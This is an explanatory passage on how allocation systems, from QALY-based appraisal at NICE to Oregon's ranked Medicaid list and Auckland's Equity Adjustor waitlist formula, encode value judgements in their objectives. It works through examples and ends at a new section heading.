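# Choosing the objectives of AI allocation systems: what NICE, Oregon and the QALY disputes show

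## What is the objective of an allocation system, and where do value judgements enter it?

An allocation system is a procedure for sharing out something scarce among people who could all benefit from it. In health care, the scarce thing may be a donor organ, an intensive-care bed, a slot in an operating theatre, or a public insurer's budget for medicines. Either a committee with a rulebook or software can do the sharing. Allocative AI is any program, from a simple scoring formula to a language model, that ranks people or options for a scarce good or decides who receives it.

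Every allocation system needs an objective, the quantity that it maximises or ranks by. Suppose a head teacher has ten free tutoring places and forty pupils who want one. She decides to use the places to produce as many exam passes as possible, so the number of passes is her objective. She can't observe who would pass with help, so she uses mock exam marks as a proxy (a measurable stand-in for what she cares about). She also moves pupils from poor households up the list as if tutoring would help them a fifth more than it does. That extra fifth is a value parameter, meaning a number or rule in the objective that expresses a value judgement.

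Then she sees that all ten places on the list have gone to pupils a few marks short of a pass, because the weakest pupils will probably fail with or without a tutor. She doesn't want this list, because "most passes" was not quite what she meant. The arithmetic is correct, and the mock exam may be an excellent predictor. This is a specification failure, a case in which the objective as written yields allocations that the people who wrote it or the people affected reject on reflection.

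Ferzana (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, writes the medical version of her problem as a constrained maximisation:

$$\max_{\pi} \sum_i \sum_j \pi_{ij}\, \mathbb{E}[u(p_i, r_j)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i \pi_{ij} \le C_j$$

Here $u(p_i, r_j)$ is the health that patient $i$ gains from resource $j$ compared with going without it, $\pi_{ij}$ is 1 if the patient gets the resource and 0 if not, and $C_j$ is the number of units available. A better model gives better estimates of $u$ but does not determine what $u$ should include.

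Ferzana also simulated 500 invented patients competing for 50 imaging slots and 30 monitored beds, under policies that used the same risk predictions. A policy that prioritised patients by how much the resources would reduce their risk, weighted by severity, scored 18 to 25% higher than one that prioritised patients above a fixed level of risk. Some of that lead arose because the scoring used the same severity weights as the winning policy, so the result gives a hospital that disagrees with those weights little reason to prefer that policy.

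### Two bodies that wrote their objectives down

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service (NHS) on whether new medicines and other technologies are worth their price. The NHS must normally fund a medicine within three months of NICE recommending it. NICE's recommendations cover England and Wales (Dawoud, Raad and colleagues, 2026, *NICE Methods Changes*). NICE recommends 91% of the treatments it evaluates, around 70 a year.

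Oregon instead uses a ranked list to decide which treatments to fund under Medicaid, the public insurance programme for Americans on low incomes, which covers about 1.4 million people in the state. In 1989 its legislature created an independent commission of five physicians, a public health nurse, a social worker and four representatives of purchasers and consumers, according to DiPrete and Coffman's *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon*. The commission, which became the Health Evidence Review Commission after a merger in 2011, ranks pairs of conditions and treatments from most to least important, and the legislature decides how far down the list Medicaid pays. The funding line is at line 470 until 31 December 2026. The federal government has told Oregon to stop using the list by 1 January 2027, as the Oregon Health Authority's *Oregon Health Plan (OHP) Benefit Update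 Project* explains.

### From a state of health to a cost per QALY

NICE measures benefit in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. It calculates them by multiplying each year of life by a utility value for the person's health that year. Full health has a utility of 1, being dead has a utility of 0, and states that people judge worse than dead have negative values. Patients describe their health on a questionnaire, and a value set based on the general public's survey answers converts each description into a utility value. Someone who lives four years at 0.5 therefore gets 2 QALYs, the same as someone who lives two years in full health.

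That equivalence rests on two assumptions, both of which NICE names. "Constant proportional trade-off" means that people would give up the same share of their remaining life to be rid of a condition whether they had five years left or thirty. "Additive independence" means that the value of a year in one health state doesn't depend on the states before and after it. One can easily imagine patients for whom neither assumption holds, and NICE asks for evidence where the assumptions don't suit a particular case.

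The next step is a subtraction. Only what a treatment adds to current care counts, and the same goes for its price:

$$\text{cost per QALY} = \frac{\text{cost with the treatment} - \text{cost with current care}}{\text{QALYs with the treatment} - \text{QALYs with current care}}$$

Economists call this quantity the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio. Deciding whether to buy also requires knowing the opportunity cost, which is the health lost elsewhere when money goes to one use instead of another.

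*Mutually Exclusive Interventions in the Cost-Effectiveness Bookshelf* sets out how health economists picture the allocation of a health budget as a bookshelf. Each book is a treatment. Its height is the number of QALYs it produces per dollar and its width is its total cost to the system, so the area of its spine is the health it produces. A bookend marks the limit of the budget. A health service gets the most health by arranging the books from tallest to shortest and paying for those to the left of the bookend. Any new book then pushes an old one off, and the swap gains health only if the new book is taller than the one it displaces. *Opportunity costs in health care* (Sampson, Leech and Garcia-Lorenzo, 2023) describes the opportunity cost of a new technology as "the best book that no longer fits on the shelf".

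The threshold is the highest cost per QALY at which a treatment normally counts as good value. On this view, it ought to equal the cost per QALY of the least cost-effective treatment the budget can cover. NICE accepts this principle but says it lacks complete information on the costs and QALYs of everything the NHS does, so it uses a range instead, currently £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY.

Finally, NICE discounts both future costs and future health benefits by 3.5% a year, so a QALY twenty years from now counts for about half as much as a QALY today.

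### A worked example

Suppose a health service has £3.6 million and two ways to spend it. (The figures are invented, and the service pays the whole cost at the start.) A cancer drug costs £40,000 per patient. Without it patients live for one year at a utility of 0.5, and with it they live for five years at 0.5. An arthritis operation costs £72,000. Patients live another twenty years either way, at 0.6 without the operation and 0.8 with it. Leave discounting out for the moment:

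- Cancer drug: (5 × 0.5) − (1 × 0.5) = 2 QALYs, at £20,000 per QALY.
- Arthritis operation: (20 × 0.8) − (20 × 0.6) = 4 QALYs, at £18,000 per QALY.

The money pays for either 90 courses of the drug, which yield 180 QALYs, or 50 operations, which yield 200. The operation ranks first, and a service that bought the drug instead would gain 20 fewer QALYs.

Each later row of this table changes one value parameter from that starting point and keeps the prices, survival times and number of patients treated the same.

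| Change | Cancer drug | Arthritis operation | Comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £20,000 per QALY; 180 QALYs in all | £18,000 per QALY; 200 QALYs in all | Operation |
| Value life with this cancer at 0.6, not 0.5 | £16,667; 216 | £18,000; 200 | Drug |
| Discount future health at 3.5% a year | £21,780; 165 | £24,473; 147 | Drug |
| Multiply QALYs by 1.7 for severe illness | £11,765; 306 | £18,000; 200 | Drug |
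| Count years of life and ignore their quality | £10,000 per year; 360 years in all | No years gained | Drug |

A shift of a tenth in one utility value is enough to reverse the order, which is worth remembering when survey methods come up.

Discounting counts against the operation because its benefits are spread over twenty years, while the drug's arrive within five. Lowering the rate from 3.5% to 1.5% puts the operation slightly ahead again, at £20,659 against £20,756. NICE lets its committees consider a 1.5% rate, but only for treatments likely to restore people to full or near-full health, for a very long time, when they would otherwise die or live a very severely impaired life. Neither treatment qualifies, because the cancer drug's patients stay at 0.5 and arthritis at 0.6 is not severe enough.

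The 1.7 is a modifier that gives some people's health gains extra weight, and NICE uses this figure for the most severe conditions. To measure severity, NICE calculates how many QALYs patients stand to lose under current care, compared with the general population of the same age and sex. If comparable people without the cancer could expect 15 QALYs and the cancer patients can expect 0.5, the patients lose 14.5 QALYs, or 97% of their future health. A loss of 14.5 QALYs gives a weight of 1.2 and a loss of 97% gives 1.7, and NICE applies the higher of the two. The arthritis patients, who lose perhaps a quarter of their future health, get no extra weight.

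In practice NICE compares each treatment with a threshold, which represents everything else the NHS might buy, rather than comparing two treatments competing for the same money. It asks analysts to report the net health benefit, which is the QALYs a treatment adds minus the QALYs the same money would produce elsewhere. At a threshold of £25,000 per QALY, the cancer drug adds 2 QALYs and displaces 1.6, for a net gain of 0.4 per patient. If the manufacturer charged £60,000, the drug would displace 2.4 QALYs and the population as a whole would lose health. The severity weight would raise the drug's benefit to 3.4 weighted QALYs, so its net benefit would be positive again. NICE openly allows its committees to recommend treatments that reduce total health, on the ground that there is a moral case for valuing some people's gains more.

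### Where the value judgements enter

The example used up several of the places where someone has to make a value judgement. The full list has six entries.

1. What the system measures. NICE counts health effects on patients and, where relevant, their carers, and it counts costs to the NHS and social services. It leaves productivity out of the standard analysis, so a treatment that gets people back to work earns nothing for their wages. Oregon's commission drew the boundary elsewhere. Under Oregon Health Authority's *Prioritization Methodology* (2013), a treatment can score points for sparing the patient's family, and for protecting other people from infection or from the consequences of untreated mental illness.

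2. Whose valuations count. In NICE's scheme patients report how they are (or a carer does it for them, in preference to a health professional), and a representative sample of the UK public determines how bad that is. If patients did the valuing too, the 0.5 in the example might well come out differently.

3. The exchange rate with money. A threshold can stand for what people would be willing to pay for health, or for the health that a fixed budget loses elsewhere, and *Cost–effectiveness thresholds* separates the two. They need not give the same figure. In its early years NICE refused to set an absolute threshold at all, partly because that would have given efficiency priority over fairness, as *National Institute for Clinical Excellence and its value judgments* reports. Moving the threshold leaves the order of treatments alone and changes whether patients get them. With discounting, both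 treatments in the example fall between £20,000, where NICE's range began until 2026, and £25,000, where it begins now. Oregon's formula has no exchange rate of this kind, because cost only breaks ties.

4. Extra weights. NICE's default is that every QALY counts the same, which is also a weighting. Discounting weights people's health by when it arrives. Oregon multiplied its scores by a weight for the category of care, from 100 for maternity and newborn care down to 1 for care with little or no effect on health. Treatment for schizophrenia scored 75 × (8 + 4 + 4 + 0) × 3 × 1 = 3,600, where 75 is the weight for managing chronic disease, the bracket adds up points for healthy life, suffering, effects on other people and vulnerability, and the last two factors stand for effectiveness and need. A minor sprain scored 2. Had the commission filed schizophrenia under nonfatal conditions, with a weight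 of 20, the same points would have come to 960.

5. Forbidden considerations. NICE's *Our principles* rules out the "rule of rescue", the strong pull to save an identifiable person in immediate danger whatever the cost. NICE also doesn't change its approach because patients may have brought an illness on themselves, or because the illness carries a stigma. The line isn't perfectly clean: behaviour can count if it is likely to continue and to make the treatment work less well. What belongs on the forbidden list is itself in dispute, and disability advocates argue that QALYs devalue life with a disability, so that the measure lets in something it should keep out.

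6. The rule for changing any of this. NICE has a legal duty to consult on its procedures, yet it was the government that decided to raise the threshold in 2026. In Oregon the legislature may move the funding line but may not reorder the list, a division of labour that DiPrete and Coffman trace to the programme's founding aims. It gave the state no protection against a federal instruction to abandon the ranking.

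### The same places in a machine-scored waiting list

None of this depends on QALYs or a national agency. From 31 October 2022, Auckland's public hospital service used a scoring formula called the Equity Adjustor to order its waiting lists for planned surgery. Health New Zealand's *Evaluation of two tools used for waitlist prioritisation for planned care* (2024) describes how it worked. Patients' starting scores depended on the surgical specialty, their clinical priority (from P1, the most urgent, to P4) and their ethnic group. Patients who lived outside Auckland got 20 points on joining. Scores rose every day, and faster after a long wait. Each step up a ten-step scale of deprivation added 0.02 points a day. Booking staff contacted patients whose scores had reached a threshold.

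The formula measured a patient's claim to an early phone call. It did not estimate how much good the operation would do, beyond whatever the clinician had factored into the priority category. Two of its inputs were loose proxies. The deprivation scale describes the average for an area, so a poor patient on a prosperous street scored as prosperous. Any address outside Auckland counted as rural, even one in the middle of another town.

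The formula rationed theatre time, but it still set exchange rates between criteria. A patient from the most deprived tenth of areas gained 0.18 points a day, which exceeds the 20 points for living outside Auckland after about sixteen weeks. Both amounts were small compared with the starting scores of urgent patients. The booking threshold served the same purpose as NICE's threshold or Oregon's funding line, except that the doctors in charge of each service reviewed it about once a fortnight and adjusted it to fit their capacity.

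The designers gave extra weight to Māori patients, who generally had the highest starting scores in every category but P1, and then to Pacific patients. They justified this by citing long-standing inequities in access to surgery and the state's obligations under the Treaty of Waitangi. Patients with no recorded ethnicity received the same weight as non-Māori, non-Pacific patients. The designers also intended that no patient should outscore a more urgent one who had waited just as long, and staff reportedly looked for exceptions and corrected them by hand.

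The first set of points reflected the valuations of an analyst and a surgeon in the urology department and some colleagues, who chose them from a general impression of what would be useful. They adjusted the points by trying settings, talking to staff and looking at charts of waiting times, which the evaluation calls "iterative tuning". Nobody ran a regression to find out which patients were waiting longer, or by how much. Until August 2023, a service's clinical director could change the points with an analyst's help, and the change took effect at once. After that, a governance committee had to approve any change. The developers kept no record of what they had changed or when.

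The review panel concluded that this kind of adjustment was legally and ethically justifiable, but that the developers had not built this one to a good standard. It could not determine whether the formula had narrowed any gap in waiting times, because other reforms happened at the same time and nobody had set up the data collection. The panel wanted hospitals already using the tool to keep it, under conditions, while a better approach was developed. RNZ's *Health NZ drops tool that factored in ethnicity for waitlists* (2024) reports that the agency dropped it instead, with the support of a health minister who believed health need should come first. Auckland returned to its earlier system for managing the lists, which also uses weights, though these were outside the panel's remit.

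## What happened when Oregon ranked treatments by formula?

Oregon's commission set out to use a single formula to rank every treatment that Medicaid might pay for, but dropped the formula after seeing the first list. It made its changes in public, about thirty years earlier and on a much larger scale than the developers who tuned Auckland's points, who kept no record of what they changed.

### More people, fewer treatments

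In 1987 Oregon's legislature stopped Medicaid from paying for most organ transplants. *Oregon's New Medical Plan Seeks to Ration Treatment* (Los Angeles Times, 1991) reported that legislators had meant to pay for prenatal care for more than 1,200 women instead. Later in 1987 Coby Howard, a seven-year-old on Medicaid, needed a bone marrow transplant for leukaemia. His family tried to raise $100,000 for it, and he died in December.

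According to *The Oregon Health Plan* (Bodenheimer, 1997), John Kitzhaber, an emergency doctor and president of the state senate, saw three options for a legislature short of money. It could remove people from Medicaid, pay doctors less, or cover fewer treatments. He thought removing people was the worst option, and that low fees already drove doctors away. He could accept cutting treatments if the least useful ones went first.

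The law he steered through in 1989 opened Medicaid to everyone below the federal poverty level, only 57% of whom had qualified before. If money ran short, the state had to find more or drop treatments from the bottom of a ranked list upwards. It could not remove people or cut fees. The law required the commission to rank treatments "from the most important to the least important", according to their comparative benefit to the population, but gave it little guidance on how to do so.

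### Cost, benefit and duration

The commission began by giving each pair of a condition and a treatment a score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{C}{NB \times D}$$

$C$ is the cost in dollars. $NB$, the net benefit, is the improvement in the patient's quality of life on a scale from 0 to 1, and $D$ is the number of years the improvement lasts. Oregon ranked the treatment with the lowest score first. The score is a cost per QALY, except that Oregon compared each treatment with no treatment, whereas NICE compares it with current care.

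To estimate net benefit, about fifty panels of clinicians judged how a typical patient would be doing after five years, with and without treatment. The patient could be in perfect health, in one of up to three states of illness, or dead. A telephone survey of the public then supplied ratings of how bad each state of illness was.

Terdal (2024), in *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List*, gave Oregon's legislators a copy of the most thorough study of the method, a 1992 evaluation by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. Its analysts worked through the case of surgery for children with chronic inflammation of the middle ear:

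| State after five years | Value | Chance without surgery | Chance with surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect health | 1.000 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Ear pain or trouble hearing | 0.783 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Trouble learning or thinking clearly, with limits on recreation | 0.571 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Dead | 0 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Expected value | | 0.721 | 0.962 |

The net benefit is 0.962 − 0.721 = 0.241. The commission assumed this benefit would last 69 years, so the operation yields 16.6 QALYs. The operation costs $1,500, so its score is about $90 per QALY.

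In the bottom row of chances, the panel estimated that 15% of untreated children would be dead within five years, which seems far too high for an ear disease. More than half of the benefit depends on this estimate. If the risk of death were 1% with or without treatment, and the other 14% of untreated children were healthy, the net benefit would drop to 0.101 and the score would rise to $215.

The values in the second column had troubles of their own. Interviewers from Oregon State University made about 4,500 calls to get 1,001 completed interviews, and asked people to rate health problems from 0 ("as bad as death") to 100 (good health). An appendix to the 1992 evaluation, *Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences*, compares the resulting weights with those from an earlier survey in San Diego that had used much the same health states. More than half were within 20% of each other,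 but three were wildly different:

| Health problem | Taken off perfect health, Oregon | Taken off perfect health, San Diego |
|---|---|---|
| In bed, or in a wheelchair that someone else controls | 0.560 | 0.077 |
| Using a walker, or a wheelchair under one's own control | 0.373 | 0.060 |
| Losing consciousness from seizures, blackouts or coma | 0.114 | 0.407 |

The order of the questions probably explains the gap. Interviewers first described a person who was in hospital, confined to bed or a wheelchair, in need of help with eating, and subject to blackouts. They then removed these problems one at a time, and analysts used the change in the rating as the weight of the problem removed. Interviewers removed blackouts first, when the person's other problems were so severe that the change barely improved the rating. They removed the wheelchair last, so its weight was the whole remaining difference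 from perfect health. As a result, blackouts or coma received a lower weight than acne or being overweight, which was weighted at 0.215.

Thirty-eight percent of respondents also contradicted themselves at least once during the interview. Eight people rated the best possible health below the worst.

### One operation or 105 teeth

The commission released a draft list in May 1990, and people hated it. Capping a tooth with exposed pulp ranked almost level with surgery for ectopic pregnancy, a pregnancy outside the womb that can kill the woman. Splints for painful jaw joints ranked beside appendectomy.

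David Eddy, a physician who had written widely on cost-effectiveness, defended the logic of these pairs in the medical journal JAMA in 1991. Baker (1999), in *Cost-Effectiveness Articles*, takes students through the argument. The money for one ectopic pregnancy operation would cap 105 teeth. When two treatments score the same, their benefits must stand in the same ratio as their costs:

$$\frac{C_{\text{operation}}}{B_{\text{operation}}} = \frac{C_{\text{cap}}}{B_{\text{cap}}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{B_{\text{operation}}}{B_{\text{cap}}} = \frac{C_{\text{operation}}}{C_{\text{cap}}} = 105$$

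Here $B$ is net benefit times duration. The commission's figures put the benefit of the operation at roughly 105 times that of a cap, so they did account for the lives it saves. The near-tie means only that a dollar spent on either treatment buys about the same amount of health. Appendectomy scored $122 per QALY. A jaw splint that cost $122 and raised someone's quality of life by 0.2 for five years would tie with appendectomy, since that gain is exactly one QALY.

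Eddy also pointed out that a method like this is only worth having if it can surprise its users, because the commissioners wouldn't need the calculation if they already knew what was important.

David Hadorn, another physician, had taken the opposite view in the same journal earlier that year. He blamed the objective, because a formula that adds up health per dollar leaves out the rule of rescue. On this view, the list would have failed even with perfect data.

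Eddy blamed the failure on errors in the costs, loosely defined health states and some missing values, according to *Cost Containment in Oregon*, a letter to JAMA about his article. Baker adds poor estimates of outcomes and durations, and categories that were too broad. The commission had grouped many thousands of possible combinations of diagnosis and procedure into about 1,600 pairs, so one score might cover patients with very different prospects.

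The two men disagreed less than this suggests, because Eddy counted the rule of rescue among the missing values. He proposed using new survey questions to measure the satisfaction people get from knowing that others will be rescued, which he called "vicarious utility". Baker reasonably doubts that this would work, since the questions would be even harder to answer than those the commission had already asked.

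Hans and Hall (1992), in *The Oregon Plan*, criticized Oregon for ranking whole treatments against each other, such as all heart bypasses against all hip replacements. Economists normally ask whether to do a few more of one or a few more of the other. Better numbers for the average patient wouldn't solve the problem with Oregon's ranking, because a bypass helps some patients a great deal and others little. A single rank for all bypasses therefore doesn't describe any choice that a health service faces.

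DiPrete and Coffman, who were on the commission's staff, drew a different conclusion. They recall that the draft list conflicted with the judgement of every commissioner, physician or not. They think the formula could measure the cost of remedying a condition but not the importance of treating it. This isn't quite right, because the 105-fold gap in benefit is a measure of importance. The formula lacked a rule to stop 105 small benefits from counting as much as one very large one.

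Better data would have removed many absurdities, such as the 15% death rate for ear surgery, but not this kind of near-tie. Any ranking by cost per unit of benefit will put some cheap, minor treatment next to some expensive, life-saving one, because a low cost can make up for a small benefit. Somebody who still finds the result absurd after hearing about the 105 teeth is objecting to adding up many people's small benefits and weighing the total against saving one life.

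Oregon did not discount future benefits. Discounting is a standard correction, but it would have made the ranking worse for someone who gives priority to saving lives. At NICE's rate of 3.5% a year, 69 years of benefit count as about 26. The benefits of an operation that saves a young woman's life are spread over decades, while those of a tooth cap come soon, so discounting would have pushed the operation below the cap.

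### Categories first, then line by line

For its next list, finished in 1991, the commission dropped cost and duration from the formula. It defined 17 categories of care, ranked them, and used net benefit only to sort treatments within each category.

Commissioners scored every category from 1 to 10 for its value to society, its value to a person at risk of needing it, and how essential it was to a basic package. They compared and debated their scores, revised them, and then moved some categories by agreement. The top category was treatment that prevents death from an acute condition and leads to full recovery. Maternity care came second, and life-saving treatment without full recovery came third. Treatment that brings little or no improvement came last. In effect, the commission had built the rule of rescue into the order of the categories, so no number of tooth caps could outweigh saving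 a life.

The commission counted a condition as fatal if at least 1% of untreated patients died of it. The 15% death rate given for the untreated ear disease was well above that threshold, yet the commission classed the operation under chronic nonfatal conditions, and it ended up at line 355 of 709. It seems that nobody believed the 15% figure. A recurring condition could be classed as acute or chronic, and the choice might move it far up or down the list.

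The commissioners then went through the list line by line and moved whatever looked wrong. Staff thought this moved about a quarter of the pairs. The Office of Technology Assessment compared the final order with the one that categories and net benefit alone would have produced, and found that 53% of pairs had shifted by at least 25 lines and 24% by at least 100. Medical treatment for hepatorenal syndrome, a form of kidney failure in people with advanced liver disease, fell from line 166 to line 606 because many doctors consider it untreatable. Cost also affected the ranking again, with 15 of the 25 pairs costing $100,000 or more dropping by at least 100 lines.

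The analysts concluded that the survey and the clinical panels, which had taken up much of the commission's time, had surprisingly little influence on a treatment's final rank. The ranking of the categories and the final review mattered most, and both were matters of judgement.

That doesn't mean the judgement was bad. *Oregon's Medicaid ranking and cost-effectiveness* (Tengs, Meyer and colleagues, 1996) compared four versions of the list with two sets of cost-effectiveness estimates, one from published economic studies and one from the commission. It used rank correlations, which are +1 when two lists have the same order, 0 when their orders are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

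| List | Correlation with published estimates | Correlation with Oregon's own estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | −0.08 | +0.99 |
| 1991 | +0.39 | +0.06 |
| 1992 | +0.25 | −0.05 |
| 1993 | +0.24 | −0.03 |

The top row is good evidence for Eddy's side of the argument. The commission had applied its formula almost perfectly, but to numbers that bore no relation to what economists had found elsewhere. Published estimates also depend on assumptions, so they are only a rough standard for comparison. The second row shows, surprisingly, that a list that largely ignored cost came closer to published cost-effectiveness than the list the commission had designed to rank treatments by it. Experienced people who moved treatments by hand apparently corrected some of the errors in the data. The correlation was still a modest 0.39, and Tengs and colleagues infer that other considerations also influenced the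 ranking.

In the summer of 1991 the legislature raised Medicaid spending by 10% and agreed to fund the first 587 treatments on the list. Surgery for a slipped disc, ranked 588, was the first treatment excluded. State senators voted against applying the same cut-off to their own health insurance, and one of the plan's early supporters told the Los Angeles Times that it felt like a broken promise.

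### The refusal of August 1992

The federal government partly funds Medicaid, so Oregon needed its permission to depart from the federal rules. Louis Sullivan, the US health secretary, refused permission on 3 August 1992. The Americans with Disabilities Act had come into force the month before. His department found "considerable evidence" that the list rested in substantial part on the premise that a disabled person's life is worth less than other people's.

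The department's lawyers had three complaints about the method, and the one about the telephone survey drew the most attention. People without a disability tend to rate life with it as worse than people who have it do, and the commission's own report had acknowledged this bias. Oregon replied that the survey's influence was real but limited. But the lawyers cited the state's own test, in which replacing every survey value with 0.5 moved more than 120 services by at least 30 places, more than 50 of them by at least 50 places, and one by 161.

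The lawyers also objected to the values that commissioners had used to rank categories and move treatments by hand. Two of these values, "quality of life" and "ability to function", favoured patients who could be restored to full health and independence.

The department's last complaint was about specific lines on the list. Liver transplants for alcoholic cirrhosis were at line 690, which was not funded, while transplants for other cirrhosis were at line 366. The department could find no medical reason for the gap, and it considered alcoholism a disabling condition. It suggested that Oregon follow Medicare, which covered these patients if they had enough social support to help them through rehabilitation. It raised a similar objection to withholding life support from babies born before 23 weeks and weighing under 500 grams.

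Bodenheimer calls the grounds "somewhat questionable" and reports a suspicion in Oregon that President Bush, facing an election, didn't want to become known as the rationing president. The legal argument had substance all the same. The survey had marked down life in a wheelchair several times as heavily as the San Diego survey had, probably because of the order of the questions. On the other hand, the commissioners' hands had moved far more treatments than the survey did. (A later section takes up whether quality weights discriminate against disabled people in general.)

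To win approval, the commission had to remove everything derived from the telephone survey. As DiPrete and Coffman understood the federal position, the only safe factors were whether a treatment prevents death and what it costs. According to Tengs and colleagues, the list that went into use relied mainly on improvement in five-year survival and on commissioners' judgement. The state also took some care off the list, including care for extremely premature babies, and guaranteed its funding. The Clinton administration approved the plan in March 1993, and it began on 1 February 1994.

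Baker reports that the change angered Robert Kaplan, who had developed the scale behind the survey. A list that counts only survival and complete cures gives no credit for improving a disabled person's life without curing the disability, so the change created a new disadvantage for some of the people it was meant to protect.

Bodenheimer reports that 85% of items stayed in almost the same place on the revised list, although Oregon used an entirely different method to produce it. That fits the Office of Technology Assessment's finding that the commissioners' judgement had largely determined the ranking.

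The ranking became less open, though. The survey weights were poor, but they were printed in a table, and federal lawyers could point to the ones they disliked. DiPrete and Coffman say that many of the same public values still shaped the list after 1993 through the commissioners' judgement, but nobody could look those values up.

### A scoring formula that needed fewer corrections

The commission rebuilt the list in 2006, and the new version took effect in January 2008. According to *2006 Biennial Review of the Prioritized List*, the aim was to give more weight to prevention and to managing chronic disease, so that the programme would not wait for people to fall ill before spending money on them. The method brought back a formula, of a very different kind from the one of 1990:

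$$\text{score} = W \times (H + S + P + V + T) \times E \times N$$

This formula produced the schizophrenia score in the previous section. $W$ is the category weight, and the bracket contains the points for healthy life ($H$, up to 10), suffering ($S$, up to 5), other people ($P$, up to 5) and vulnerability ($V$, up to 5). $T$ gives up to 5 more points for preventing complications, but only in the two categories for treatment that aims to modify or cure a disease. $E$ is effectiveness, from 0 to 5, and $N$ is how often diagnosed patients need medical care, from 0 to 1.

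The minor sprain that scored 2 in the previous section shows how the parts combine. Sprains heal by themselves, so $W$ is 5. The sprain gets one point for healthy life and one for suffering. Treatment is only moderately effective ($E$ = 2), and patients need it a tenth of the time:

$$5 \times (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) \times 2 \times 0.1 = 2$$

The formula no longer uses cost per QALY, duration or the survey. Because it multiplies its factors, a low score on one can pull down the total for a treatment that does well on the others. A treatment with an effectiveness of zero scores zero, however much suffering the condition causes.

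The Oregon Health Authority reports that commissioners had to correct fewer than 5% of lines by hand, compared with over 70% under the previous method. That is a large improvement in one respect, since outsiders can recalculate a score, unlike a hunch. It is weaker evidence that the formula measured importance correctly. People had once judged where a line belonged, and now they had to judge the 4 for suffering and the 75 for chronic disease, so some of the judgement had only moved from the end of the process to the beginning.

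The list again ranked some treatments in an odd order. The National Center for Policy Analysis, a think tank critical of the plan, complained that weight-loss surgery for people with type 2 diabetes ranked 33rd, ahead of repairing a closed hip fracture (89th) and operating on a hernia with signs of strangulation (176th). The category weights probably explain much of this. Managing chronic disease has a weight of 75, while closed fractures are listed under nonfatal conditions, which have a weight of 20. A fracture therefore needs 3.75 times as many points from the other factors to get the same score.

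Nobody with a broken hip lost treatment because of the change, since all of these treatments ranked well above the funding line, where the order doesn't affect what Medicaid covers. DiPrete and Coffman expected the set of unfunded treatments to stay almost the same under the new method if the legislature kept spending at the same level.

### What the separation of powers achieved

Legislators could decide only where to draw the funding line, which seems to have protected the ranking fairly well. A patient group or manufacturer that wanted its treatment moved up had to persuade the commission, usually with evidence, rather than win over a budget committee. Cochlear implants rose after better outcome data came in, and so did treatment for chronic hepatitis C once interferon was available. DiPrete and Coffman say that legislators accepted the arrangement. Both worked for the programme and would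 be expected to think well of it, but the separation did last for more than three decades.

The list did much less to control the budget. Legislators moved the line from 606 to 581 in 1996. The next year they tried to move it to 574, but the federal Medicaid agency would go no further than 578 and made clear that it would not favour more cuts soon. When revenue fell, the state restricted eligibility and payments to doctors, which the plan had set out to avoid. *Oregon's Experiment with Prioritizing Public Health Care Services* (Perry and Hotze, 2011) describes the most damaging episode. In 2003 Oregon split its programme in two and charged higher premiums to many of the people who had gained coverage under the expansion. Enrolment in that group fell from 104,000 to 49,000.

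Besides federal reluctance, the list itself made deeper cuts difficult. In the 2007 list, serious, treatable conditions began to appear just above line 530, so cutting much deeper would have meant refusing care that patients plainly needed and couldn't afford. The unfunded treatments also accounted for only about 10% of the cost of the whole list, because many expensive treatments ranked high and Medicaid always paid for diagnosis.

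In practice, patients also sometimes received treatments that fell below the line. By 1997, 87% of members belonged to managed-care plans, which received a fixed sum per person and could choose to pay for unfunded treatments. Bodenheimer describes one plan that approved high-dose chemotherapy and a bone marrow transplant for a nine-year-old with a brain tumour. The treatment cost $75,000, had no proven benefit, and was below the line. Ten years after Coby Howard's death, a committee had made the kind of decision about an individual child that the list was meant to prevent. Some doctors got round the list more quietly, by recording a diagnosis that Medicaid would fund.

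Even so, the plan was not a failure. It brought more than 100,000 people into Medicaid in its first three years, and the share of Oregonians without insurance fell from 14% to 12% between 1991 and 1995, while the national figure rose from 14% to 15%. It is doubtful how much the ranking contributed to these gains. Perry and Hotze report the view that a cigarette tax and managed care contributed more.

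### The end of the funding line

The funding line has not moved since 2012, according to the Oregon Health Authority. In 2026 it stood at 470 out of 641. The legislature's only decision was where to set the line, and that had become a formality well before federal officials took the decision away.

The agreement that has governed Oregon's Medicaid programme since 2022 ends the state's exemption from the ordinary rules on the amount, duration and scope of benefits by 1 January 2027. In a letter to legislators, the Oregon Health Authority (2026) reported that federal officials had confirmed this in January. Without the exemption, the state may not refuse a treatment because of where it ranks relative to the funding line, and it must cover medically necessary care within the categories that other states use. A bill to update state law accordingly failed in the 2026 session, but the agency said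 it would make the change under its existing powers.

*Notice of Intent* (Wilson, 2026), published in April, contains the draft plan, which keeps everything that Medicaid covered in 2026. In 2025 the commission reviewed the treatments below the line with clinical experts and identified those that meet the state's definition of medical necessity. Medicaid will cover these from January 2027, including treatment for tension headaches and fibromyalgia. The agency estimated that this would raise its payments to health plans by 0.7%. That is far less than the tenth of total cost that once lay below the line, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the new coverage excludes treatments the commission judged unnecessary.

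The commission remains, and it still holds public meetings and reviews evidence. The list also remains, as a guide to when a treatment is medically necessary. A guideline that used to place weight-loss surgery on a funded line (line 317 by 2026) will instead set out when the surgery is necessary for the conditions on that line.

The main difference for patients is the grounds on which the state can refuse to pay for treatment. Under the old rules it could agree that a treatment was medically necessary and still decline to pay because the treatment ranked too low, with some exceptions. From January a refusal normally has to rest on medical necessity or on the limits of the benefit categories, and a patient can appeal and ask for an individual medical review. This partly answers the Office of Technology Assessment's 1992 warning that patients with excellent prospects would go without treatment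 because they shared a line on the ranked list with people whose prospects were poor.

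## What is a year of healthy life worth, and who may change the figure?

Oregon let its politicians set one number, the position of the funding line. NICE's threshold serves a similar purpose in England, but no politician changed it for a quarter of a century. In December 2025 the British government agreed to raise the threshold as part of a trade deal with the United States.

### How the range came about

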